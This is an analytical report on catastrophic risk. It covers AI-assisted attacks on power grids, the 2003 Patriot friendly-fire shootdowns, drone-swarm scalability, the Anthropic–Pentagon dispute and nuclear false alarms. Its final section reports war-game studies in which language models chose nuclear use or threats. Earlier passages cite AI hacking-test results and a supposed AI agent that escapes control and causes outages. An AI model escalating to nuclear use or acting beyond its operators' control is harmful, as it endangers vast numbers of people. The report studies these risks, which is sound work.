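The Washington Free Beacon opinion column *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy* cites a claim by Jon Wellinghoff, a former head of the federal agency that regulates US electricity transmission, that knocking out nine substations could black out the whole country for more than a year and a half. An outage that long implies wrecked equipment, because utilities could quickly re-energise substations that an attacker had only switched off. The claim is mostly about how few sites the grid depends on, and it doesn't show that hackers could destroy the equipment at those sites. Destroying equipment is much of the difficulty in GovAI's first pathway.

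### The Lloyd's scenario

*Business Blackout*, a 2015 report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, describes a much more expensive scenario. Hackers leave 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C. without power. The attack costs the US economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version, according to Insurance Journal.

The blackout itself is about the same size as GovAI's. In the middle version of the scenario, half the power returns within three days and 90 percent within three weeks. If supply recovers steadily between those points, the average person affected spends about 7.7 days without power, for a total of about 710 million person-days.

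| Blackout | People affected | Length | Person-days | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | 225,000 | Up to 6 hours | At most 56,250 | No estimate used here |
| North America, 2003 | 50 million | About a day (assumed average) | 50 million | $4–10 billion (US only) |
| GovAI's scenario | 100 million | 7 days | 700 million | $100 billion |
| Lloyd's, middle version | 93 million | 7.7 days on average | 710 million | $544 billion |

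Much of the gap in damage comes from the indirect losses that Lloyd's counted. In the middle version, direct losses to businesses and households are about $130 billion, or $183 per person-day, which is close to GovAI's rate. Indirect losses to the economy over the following five years add about $414 billion. Including them makes a $100 billion attack easier, because a much smaller blackout, of about 130 million person-days, would be enough.

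The two studies also differ on what the attackers can do. Lloyd's wanted to estimate what insurers would have to pay (between $21.4 billion and $71.1 billion), so it assumed the attack succeeds. In its scenario, hackers damage 50 generators, which is within GovAI's range of dozens to hundreds of targets. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that only 10 percent of the targeted generators need to fail for the blackout to spread, provided conditions favour the attacker, such as high demand and low reserves. The scenario is useful for estimating the harm from a successful attack, but it provides little evidence of how likely one is.

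### How much AI might help

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues tried to quantify AI's contribution to nine kinds of cyberattack. Two are attempts to sabotage critical infrastructure, one at a small facility and the other at a large one. Both involve the same attackers, who rank fourth on a five-level scale that runs from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. By changing only the target, the researchers could test whether AI lets attackers move up to larger, better-defended facilities.

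Each model calculates expected annual loss by multiplying the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. An attacker has to complete every stage, so the probability of success is the product of the probabilities of completing each stage, given that the earlier ones succeeded.

The researchers first estimated each factor for attackers without useful AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two hacking tests, Cybench (40 competition puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). A computer drew thousands of random values from the estimators' ranges to produce a distribution of total losses.

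At the level of AI available in October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine cases, including both infrastructure cases. For the large facility, the estimators reasoned that AI could not yet help much with sophisticated exploits, but that an AI able to solve every task in the tests probably could. At that higher level, the number of attackers targeting large facilities grew faster than the number targeting small ones, but successful attacks rose less at large facilities.

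Murray and colleagues produced the infrastructure estimates by having Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values. They used this method for every case except ransomware against small businesses, which nine human specialists also estimated. In the ransomware case, Claude's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower than the humans'. The humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times as large as Claude's. AI's effect on infrastructure attacks may therefore be larger than estimated, although the human specialists could also be wrong. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

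The models also can't be used to test GovAI's main claim, because each modeled attack targets one facility and the models have no factor for the difficulty of hitting dozens at once.

AI has improved since then. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks, according to *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* from the Washington think tank CSIS. In these "capture the flag" exercises, the AI has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. CSIS takes the result as a sign that terrorist groups and individuals, as well as states, might one day carry out large attacks with AI.

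That conclusion goes well beyond the test, because capture-the-flag exercises measure the skill of breaking in, which GovAI doesn't regard as the main obstacle. Testers can come closer to a real attack with a cyber range, a simulated network in which the AI has to get from one machine to another. Some ranges include industrial controllers. But a simulation typically lacks defenders who notice the intruder and respond, and it tends to be one network, whereas a grid attacker would need access to many utilities for months. It also can't easily reproduce a control room switching to manual operation or crews driving out to a substation. A high score would show that the AI could overcome one obstacle to a grid attack. If a model scored low, that would be weak reassurance, because the next model may do better.

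Whether AI can take over the coordination is harder to judge. Much of the work is learning how each target operates, adapting tools to it and keeping track of many intrusions, which currently takes skilled people. AI agents are easy to copy, so they could plausibly reduce that need. The Washington Free Beacon column predicts that AI will weaken the protection a decentralised grid provides, because it can try thousands of simple attacks and cause a lot of damage by chance. Chance successes might shut down many small sites, as in Minnesota, but they seem less likely to shut down the right 50 at the same moment and keep them down for a week.

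### Who would carry out such an attack

GovAI treats less skilled attackers and leading states separately. It argues that an AI that could help less skilled attackers cause $100 billion in damage to the grid would probably also create more serious risks in other domains. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* series also has reports on data-destroying computer worms and bioterrorism, for example. Developers who waited for the grid scenario before adding safeguards would probably act too late to address those other dangers.

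This is a good reason not to use the grid scenario as a warning sign, but a weaker reason to ignore the grid once a warning has come, because safeguards against one threat don't always protect against another. For example, a filter that blocks questions about pathogens won't stop anyone from using the same AI to break into a utility.

Leading states may already be able to carry out such an attack, so AI might not change much for them. GovAI thinks the prospect of retaliation or escalation also strongly deters them outside an active conflict. It therefore considers the effect of lowering the barriers for these states unclear.

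AI may make attacks on the grid more likely to succeed while deterrence keeps the number of attempts close to zero. As an invented example, suppose that war with a leading state has a 1 percent chance of starting in any year, and that the state would attempt a grid attack in half of such wars. If AI raises the attack's chance of success from 10 to 30 percent, the yearly probability of a catastrophe rises from 0.05 to 0.15 percent. AI triples the risk in this example, but most of the uncertainty in the estimate is about the chance of war.

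States do prepare for that possibility. Georgia Tech describes Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign exposed in 2023, as an effort to gain hidden access to US infrastructure so that China could disrupt power and communications in a future crisis. In March, McDonnell (2026) reported in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* that the United States had so far avoided a large-scale breach of the grid. This fits GovAI's view that states can prepare for an attack without wanting to carry it out. The attacks of summer 2026 don't contradict that view, even if Iran was responsible, because GovAI's argument about restraint applies to leading states outside active conflict, and US and Israeli airstrikes on Iran had been under way since February.

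### Accidental escalation

The threat of retaliation deters only deliberate attacks. In February 2026, Axios' *The Big One* asked seven former senior officials and security experts what a major AI-enabled cyberattack might look like. They tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack.

Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, described one way this could happen, in which a state breaks into systems critical to food and water supplies, loses control of an AI agent there and unintentionally causes an outage. He also expects the United States to respond to an attack, and "not necessarily only in cyberspace". Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, worries that if AI both carries out attacks and detects them, leaders may have to rely on information that only machines have assessed when deciding whether to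 retaliate.

An accident is unlikely to produce GovAI's blackout directly. A runaway agent would have to disrupt dozens of suitable targets and keep the power off for a week without anyone planning it. The more plausible route to catastrophe is a small outage that looks like an act of war and provokes a large response. Most of the harm would then come from the war, which GovAI's estimate of grid damage doesn't cover. The officials' concern is therefore compatible with GovAI's view of deliberate attacks, but it makes deterrence less reassuring.

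The people Axios interviewed disagreed about the danger. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, thought an attack on an unprecedented scale was certain, perhaps within one year or five. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, expected a major attack to hit a few specific targets or one industry, because using up the best tools on everything at once would make no sense. Seven interviews are not a structured expert elicitation, and Axios reported no probabilities. The phrase "a scale we have not seen before" could also describe an attack that causes far less than $100 billion in damage.

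### The case for a $10 billion threshold

GovAI considers a $10 billion grid attack qualitatively easier than a $100 billion one and suggests it may be a more useful basis for deciding when an AI model needs extra safeguards. At the same cost per person-day, $10 billion corresponds to about 10 million people without power for a week. That is still about 1,200 times the disruption in Ukraine in 2015, but it is closer to past events, such as the 2003 blackout at its highest estimated cost. NotPetya, malware that spread around the world from Ukraine in 2017, caused more than $10 billion in damage and brought the shipping company Maersk to a halt for a week, according to BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse*. Its damage came from disabled computers rather than a blackout.

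An attack on a single regional grid could fall between the two thresholds. Batteries International reports an estimate by the security company Centrii that a coordinated attack on Texas's grid batteries would cost between $12 billion and $65 billion and could affect 30 million people. Centrii sells security assessments to energy companies, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Its estimate is still consistent with GovAI's figures, under which a blackout affecting 30 million people would cost about $4.3 billion a day. At that rate, Centrii's range would correspond to a blackout of between three days and two weeks.

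The lower threshold would also be easier to connect to tests. A developer could check whether its AI can help a team manage intrusions into several simulated utilities at once, and measure how much skilled labour it saves. Spare transformers would shorten a blackout regardless of the test results or who caused it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine’s Electric Grid* lists stockpiling programmes among the options for Congress.

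## Automated weapons: the 2003 Patriot shootdowns and drone swarms

A weapon that picks the wrong target can kill at once, whereas a power grid fault has to spread before it hurts many people. Some of the best-documented such mistakes involve Patriot, a US Army air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at threats. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot classified targets using programmed rules, not modern machine learning, so the case is evidence about automation and the people who supervise it.

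In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years' experience with Patriot as an Army psychologist to explain the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it can't fire until an operator authorises the shot, which makes it decision support. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which is closed-loop control. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where there are many friendly aircraft.

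### The British Tornado

Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), their display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and the interceptor killed both men on board (Ministry of Defence, *Flight Lieutenant Kevin Barry Main and Flight Lieutenant David Rhys Williams killed*).

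The British inquiry found that the classification rules were far too broad. Engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide rather than the few that Iraq might have had, and a Tornado coming in to land happened to fit the rules.

A second check should have caught the error. Military aircraft carry "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which answers a radio signal from friendly forces with a code. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded that code into the Patriot battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They could see the aircraft's symbol and that it had not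 sent a valid reply, but little of the wider air picture that might have made them doubt this information.

The inquiry lists the battery's "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was working without full links to headquarters. The crew, not the software, launched the missile. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US investigation found the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it, but the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

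### The US Navy F/A-18

Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby so that someone would double-check before any launch. But on April 2, a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

This time the system tracked a ballistic missile that didn't exist. When several Patriot radars operating close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could interfere and produce "ghost tracks", according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents. One battery reported a missile, the command centre accepted the report, and seconds later a second battery reported it too. The official summary, quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), found that the matching reports had made everyone "increasingly confident".

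Agreement between two sensors is strong evidence only if they fail independently. Suppose each radar shows a false missile once in 1,000 observations. Two independent radars would both do so once in a million. If the same interference causes the errors in both, they would both show a false missile nearly once in 1,000 observations, and the second radar would add almost no evidence.

Accounts differ on how the launch happened. According to the official summary, the command centre ordered two missiles fired. Hawley says that the officer in charge ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. He says the interceptor's seeker then searched for the phantom missile and found the F/A-18. If Hawley is right, the human check itself caused the launch, because the person giving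 the order had either forgotten or never known what the software would do.

In late March a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy system and fired a missile at the battery, but nobody was hurt.

### How a rare error became a large share of the shots

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine threatening Iraqi ballistic missiles during the 30 days of the campaign. Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about 0.005 percent. But US Patriot units fired on only 11 targets (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*), so 18 percent of their engagements hit friendly aircraft. (*Machine Failing* gives 25 percent, or three in 12, because it includes the F-16 incident.) When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, a classifier that is almost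 always right can still be wrong about a large share of the things it shoots at. Any AI system that searches for rare enemies among many civilians would have the same problem.

The automation also worked as the Army intended. Patriot engaged all nine missiles and almost certainly destroyed them, and none did any damage. Hawley thinks crews don't have time to handle a ballistic missile engagement manually. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, which he says effectively took Patriot out of the war.

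### Supervision in name only

Patriot must operate under "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody has ever clearly defined. In practice it could mean little more than a person sitting at the console. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated.

Hawley warned the Army against relying on automatic mode in 1992. Operational tests later showed that the software misclassified aircraft, but operators' training didn't include this information. The Army believed Patriot had performed very well in the 1991 Gulf War, and afterwards it cut training and put less experienced people at the controls. A general at the Army's air defence centre described the operators' working day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that better training alone would solve this, because people are bad at watching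 a system that is nearly always right.

*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on procurement. Contractors wrote the software to a fixed specification, and the Army tested whether crews could work with it only at the end, when changing the design was too expensive. The two explanations are compatible, since late testing is one reason the crews had a job that nobody could do well.

An earlier accident shows that distrusting the machine isn't a remedy either. In July 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system gave correct altitude readings for the climbing aircraft, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker would. The display didn't show whether altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings in their heads. In the 1970s an engineer who had served in Vietnam had argued,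 without success, for an indicator that would show this. Like the Patriot crews, who believed a system that was wrong, the *Vincennes* crew had minutes or less to notice the error.

After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, and an Army briefing advised running the batteries manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley reports that the Army added oversight and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Similar mistakes still occurred in later tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

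These accidents killed three people in one case and 290 in the other. Neither system could have killed a million people by mistake, because each had a limited stock of missiles built to destroy individual aircraft and missiles. The claim that autonomous weapons could cause a catastrophe depends on their being used in large numbers.

### Russell's argument about scale

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Breaking Defense that full autonomy "creates cheap, scalable weapons of mass destruction". The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) explains "scalable" by comparing autonomous weapons with rifles. A million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people, but they need a million soldiers to carry them and something like a nation state to feed and supply those soldiers. A million autonomous weapons would need only a few people to buy and program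 them.

Remote control doesn't have this effect, because each drone still needs a pilot. The argument therefore applies to drones that select their own targets, not to those that only fly themselves to a point on a map. According to Synced (2017), Russell put the price of a small armed drone at $20 to $50 and said that one truckload could wipe out a medium-sized city.

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of palm-sized drones use face recognition to hunt people down. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, accepted that the components existed but rejected the film's scenario. Mind Matters (2018) lists four assumptions he considered questionable or fanciful: that governments would mass-produce such drones to kill civilians, that no defence would work, that states couldn't keep the drones from terrorists,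 and that terrorists could coordinate attacks on that scale. A published response, excerpted in *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), called scalability "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy" and noted that the Switchblade, a small anti-personnel drone, was already being mass-produced.

The response is right that autonomy removes the need for a pilot per weapon, and the need for people has limited mass killing. In Rwanda in 1994, the killers murdered at least half a million people in about 100 days, largely with machetes and small arms, but this took a very large number of perpetrators. Autonomy leaves other constraints in place, however, and the claim of "unlimited numbers" holds only if none of them sets a limit.

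### Cost, production and defences

*Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) tests the argument against a threshold of one million deaths across several regions, over a period of minutes to several years. It cites a calculation by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. If a drone costs $100, delivery doubles the price, and half the drones kill someone, then 100,000 deaths require 200,000 drones and $40 million, or $400 per death.

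That is not especially cheap compared with existing weapons. Maas and colleagues give estimates of $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean nuclear warhead. If one killed as many people as the Hiroshima bomb, at least 140,000, it would cost about $130 to $380 per death, excluding the missile to carry it. Biological weapons may be cheaper still. Swarms are attractive because their makers wouldn't need plutonium or a toxin, which governments control more tightly than motors and batteries.

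Aguirre's result depends heavily on the 50 percent success rate. The table extends his calculation to a million deaths, with the added assumptions that each packed drone takes up one litre and a 40-foot shipping container holds 67 cubic metres.

| Share of drones that kill someone | Drones needed | Cost | Containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 million | $400 million | About 30 |
| 5 percent | 20 million | $4 billion | About 300 |
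| 1 percent | 100 million | $20 billion | About 1,500 |

On the same assumptions, one full container carries 67,000 drones and could kill about 33,000 people at the highest success rate. Russell's truckload could therefore cause a massacre, but it would not wipe out a medium-sized city.

Maas and colleagues thought production might limit the size of drone swarms. They cite a 2019 forecast that the world's armed forces would buy about 2,000 attack drones and 80,000 surveillance drones over a decade, compared with sales of about five million consumer drones in 2020 alone. Ukraine's government reported making more than two million drones in 2024, far above the military forecast, so a state at war can build enough for the first row of the table. Production limits are now a weak reason to doubt that a state could build a swarm. They are still a good reason to doubt that a terrorist group could,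 since it would also have to hide the factory.

The same war gives reason to doubt the 50 percent figure. Both sides have used millions of drones, which cause a large share of the casualties. But the total number of soldiers killed, from all causes, is in the hundreds of thousands, so most drones don't kill anyone. Civilians caught in the open would be easier targets than soldiers, who disperse, dig in and jam signals. But civilians can go indoors, and small drones have trouble getting through closed doors.

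Range and power restrict a swarm more than price does. A drone small enough to pack by the tens of thousands carries a small explosive charge and a small battery, so it flies for minutes rather than hours. Someone has to bring the containers close to the victims, and to meet the threshold this has to happen in many cities at about the same time. Insect-sized drones could be more numerous, but Maas and colleagues doubt that they could do much beyond reconnaissance. Larger drones can fly further and kill more people each, but explosives become the limiting factor.

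Defences are harder to judge. Scharre argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Debating Slaughterbots* that small drones are fragile and that militaries can shoot them down or disrupt them, although doing so cheaply and in large numbers was still a problem. Russell suggested electromagnetic weapons or a defending cloud of counter-drones in Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?*, without much confidence that they would work. Autonomy helps the attacker because an autonomous drone has no pilot link to jam. Cities also don't keep anti-drone defences ready everywhere, and they could have almost none when a first attack comes.

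### Which military uses could cause a global catastrophe

Maas and colleagues conclude that autonomous weapons are a real concern and could in principle inflict mass casualties on a city, but that swarms are unlikely to kill a million people in the near future. They see a significantly higher potential for global catastrophe where military AI interacts with nuclear weapons. The destructive power already exists there in the warheads, and a mistake or a misread warning could be enough to set off their use.

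They give no probabilities for their judgement, and their argument about production is out of date. The judgement now rests on delivery, defences, and the fact that any state able to build such a swarm has other ways to kill on that scale. Those reasons still seem good, but they depend on states' choices as much as on engineering. The judgement also depends on where the definition sets its threshold. A swarm that killed 900,000 people in one country would fall outside the definition because of both the number of deaths and the number of countries affected.

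They also leave several cases open. Drones could carry chemical or biological agents, and the danger would then depend mostly on the agent. They could attack nuclear power plants or other infrastructure, though ordinary weapons can do that too. A government could also use autonomous weapons for repression or genocide against its own population, which seems the most serious case. Such a government would control the territory, so range and air defences would hardly matter, and it would no longer need thousands of people willing to kill.

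### Autonomy in use by late 2026

Reports of "AI weapons" often mix up navigation (getting the weapon to a place), target selection (deciding what it attacks) and decision support.

Autonomy has spread fastest in navigation. In Ukraine, some drones can lock on to a target the pilot has chosen and fly the last stretch alone after jamming cuts the link. Most drones were still under remote control as of late 2025.

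Weapons that select their own targets predate the current debate. Maas and colleagues cite a 2017 survey that found 49 deployed weapon systems able to engage targets without a human operator. Israel's Harpy drone, for example, loiters until it detects a radar and then attacks it. There is much less evidence that such weapons have attacked people. A 2021 UN report suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya without an operator, but outsiders can rarely tell from the wreckage whether a drone was operating autonomously. Claims about such attacks in Ukraine are uncertain for the same reason.

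The Patriot crew made the final choice to shoot down the Tornado, so leaving that choice to a person does not always prevent mistakes. Decision support still attracts less attention because a person makes the final choice.

US policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that these weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts from this review some supervised systems that defend bases and vessels against sudden or massed attack, which is close to the job Patriot was doing in 2003.

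### Anthropic and the Department of War

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, had a dispute over who decides such limits. Anthropic already supplied its Claude AI models for classified work, and the department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up two exclusions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

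In a public statement in February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might become important for national defence, but argued that current models were not reliable enough to run them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. On surveillance, he argued that AI can assemble scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up with this use of data.

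The department replied that it did not intend to do either, that law and its own policies already set the limits, and that a private company shouldn't be able to veto lawful military operations. It worried that a supplier's restrictions could interfere during an operation. At the end of February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

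The department has a fair point about accountability, since voters can remove a government but not a contractor. Its appeal to existing policy is weaker, because "appropriate" human judgment is about as undefined as the "positive human control" that failed to protect the Tornado. Anthropic's exclusion of fully autonomous weapons also has a gap. A language model is more likely to summarise intelligence or suggest targets than to steer a missile, and the exclusion doesn't cover a system whose operator has one minute to accept its recommendation.

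## Nuclear warning and command: the 1983 false alarm and AI war games

A US nuclear war plan from 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the targeted countries alone, according to Maas and colleagues. AI could contribute to a catastrophe on that scale if it affected nuclear command and control: the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state detects an attack and decides on and orders nuclear use. (Whether a nuclear war could go on to kill everyone is a separate question, which RAND researchers have examined.)

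### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet satellite system for detecting missile launches. Tensions were high, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, as the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes. Oko's computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then reported four more.

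Petrov judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, his main reason was that a real American attack would have begun with a barrage large enough to cripple the Soviet Union, which five missiles could not do. He also distrusted the satellites and considered ground-based radar more reliable. The radar showed nothing unusual, though it could not have detected the missiles until they rose above the horizon, some minutes after launch.

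Investigators eventually traced the alarm to one satellite, Cosmos 1382, which had registered sunlight reflected off cloud tops as missile launches, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*. Programmers then rewrote the software to filter out such reflections. The United States had a similar false alarm in 1960, when an early-warning radar registered the rising moon as a Soviet missile.

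Research on Soviet nuclear planning suggests that the Soviet Union would not have launched its missiles as soon as it detected an attack, which casts doubt on the popular claim that Petrov saved the world. Soviet planners expected to absorb a first strike and retaliate with whatever survived. A warning could trigger a preliminary command that made the forces ready to fire, but they would not have fired before nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet territory. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was working towards the ability to launch while an attack was still under way, but such a launch would also have required real explosions.

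Petrov was also several levels below the people who would decide whether to launch. The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher command centres would have assessed it before the political leadership acted. A launch would therefore have been unlikely even if he had confirmed the alarm, but nobody knows what his superiors would have done. A preliminary command might have alarmed the United States if its intelligence services had noticed it, though that is speculation.

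Oko's designers were proud that a computer, rather than a person, determined whether a signal was an attack. Petrov corrected the computer's error by using information it lacked about how a nuclear war would probably start. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to catch their system's error, and almost no outside information to help them.

### How much an alarm proves

An invented example shows why even a very good sensor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an attack is under way in one hour in a million, or about once in 114 years. The sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in one hour in 10,000, or about once every 14 months. In a million hours it gives about 0.99 true alarms and 100 false ones, so

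*probability that an alarm is real = 0.99 / (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1 percent*

This is Bayes' rule, which combines how likely an event was beforehand with how well the new evidence distinguishes it from the alternatives. The result depends heavily on the circumstances.

| Situation | Probability of a real attack |
|---|---|
| One sensor gives an alarm | 1 percent |
| The same, but the sensor gives a tenth as many false alarms | 9 percent |
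| Two independent sensors both give an alarm | 99 percent |
| One sensor gives an alarm, and a second that should have seen the attack shows nothing | 0.01 percent |
| One sensor gives an alarm during a crisis, when an attack is under way in one hour in 10,000 | 50 percent |

The fourth row resembles Petrov's position after enough time had passed for radar to detect any missiles. The last row is the most worrying, because an alarm from the same sensor, with the same error rate, becomes 50 times as convincing when leaders already expect an attack. If they overestimate the risk of attack, they will also overestimate the chance that the alarm is real.

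The table also supports the best argument for using AI in warning systems. A better classifier could learn to recognise sunlight on clouds, which would reduce false alarms. AI could also compare satellite, radar and intelligence data faster than people can, leaving leaders more of the few minutes they have to decide. It might even flag an attack of only five missiles as an unlikely first strike, as Petrov did.

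How much this would help depends on whether the errors are independent, as it did with the Patriot radars. If one AI model misreads both sensors in the same way, the probability of an attack stays near 1 percent while the leader believes it is 99 percent. Engineers could train the system on many recorded false alarms but no nuclear missile attacks, so they would have to use simulations to estimate how many real attacks it would miss. Maas and colleagues add that automated safeguards can sometimes increase the overall risk, because they make a system more complicated and encourage operators to trust it too much. The case for AI in warning is plausible, but outsiders can't test it while states keep the performance of their warning systems secret.

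### Routes from AI to nuclear use

AI could affect nuclear decisions in several ways, and the evidence for them varies widely.

| Route | What is documented | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Computers have mistaken natural events for missiles | Whether modern AI would cause more false alarms or fewer |
| Intelligence analysis | Armed forces use AI to find possible targets in images | That an AI error would persuade a state that an attack was coming |
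| Advice to leaders | Armed forces have tested language models for planning, and the models sometimes recommend nuclear threats or use in experiments | That such advice would change a leader's decision |
| Faster conventional war | AI can speed up analysis and planning | That the faster pace would push a war across the nuclear threshold |
| Threats to hidden forces | States are developing better sensors and ways of tracking weapons | That AI could find enough submarines and mobile launchers to make a first strike attractive |
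| Launch authority | The Soviet Union built a partly automated system for retaliation | That a state will let AI order a launch |

The last route attracts the most attention, although few states seem interested in it. The Soviet system, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand", worked only when leaders switched it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected a nuclear attack and it had lost contact with the Kremlin, it could launch the arsenal with the help of a few human operators. As of 2023, Maas and colleagues knew of no state that had put AI directly in charge of launch decisions.

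AI's effect on hidden forces may matter more. A state that is confident its submarines will survive an attack can wait to find out whether an alarm is real, as Soviet planners intended to do with their surviving missiles. If the state comes to believe that an enemy's AI can find those submarines, waiting becomes more dangerous and it has to rely more on its warning system. AI would then make false alarms more dangerous even if it did not make them more common.

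This danger exists even if the AI doesn't work. *Doomsday AI machines could lead to nuclear war, think tank paper warns* (Miles, 2018) quotes Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argued that AI might make people "think they're going to lose if they hesitate", making war more likely while humans remain nominally in control. Maas and colleagues give a technical reason to doubt that the search would succeed soon, which is the shortage of reliable images of mobile launchers for training. But a leader who doesn't know how good the enemy's system is may assume the worst.

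Someone outside a conflict could also exploit the connection to interfere with one side's nuclear command and control, and so provoke a war between the two sides. Maas and colleagues call this catalytic escalation. It is one reason protecting a warning system from intruders matters as much as making its classifier accurate.

### War games played by language models

Most of the experimental evidence concerns advice from language models. Researchers give a model the role of a leader or adviser in an imaginary crisis and record what it chooses.

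*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first such experiments. Eight imaginary nations, all played by the same model, interacted for 14 turns, each representing a day. On each turn a nation could choose up to three of 27 kinds of action (besides sending messages), from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations and ran each combination ten times.

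In the neutral situation, where no conflict had begun, GPT-4 and Claude 2 took no nuclear actions. About 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, or 1.2 per simulation. GPT-4-Base, a version without the training that companies use to make models safer and more obedient, took nuclear actions about 7 percent of the time, or 20 per simulation. In one explanation it wrote, "We have it! Let's use it". These models are now obsolete and the result is mainly of historical interest, but it suggests that training can greatly change how readily a model escalates.

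In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. On every turn, each side assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out strategic nuclear war.

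At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). The table converts Payne's percentages for each model into counts. Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against itself.

| Model | Sides played | Reached tactical nuclear use or higher | Reached strategic nuclear threats or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
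| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

The third column may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. It counts every choice at or above the tactical level, and one of the higher choices is only a threat of strategic attack. In one game Claude chose that threat because it stayed "below actual nuclear use".

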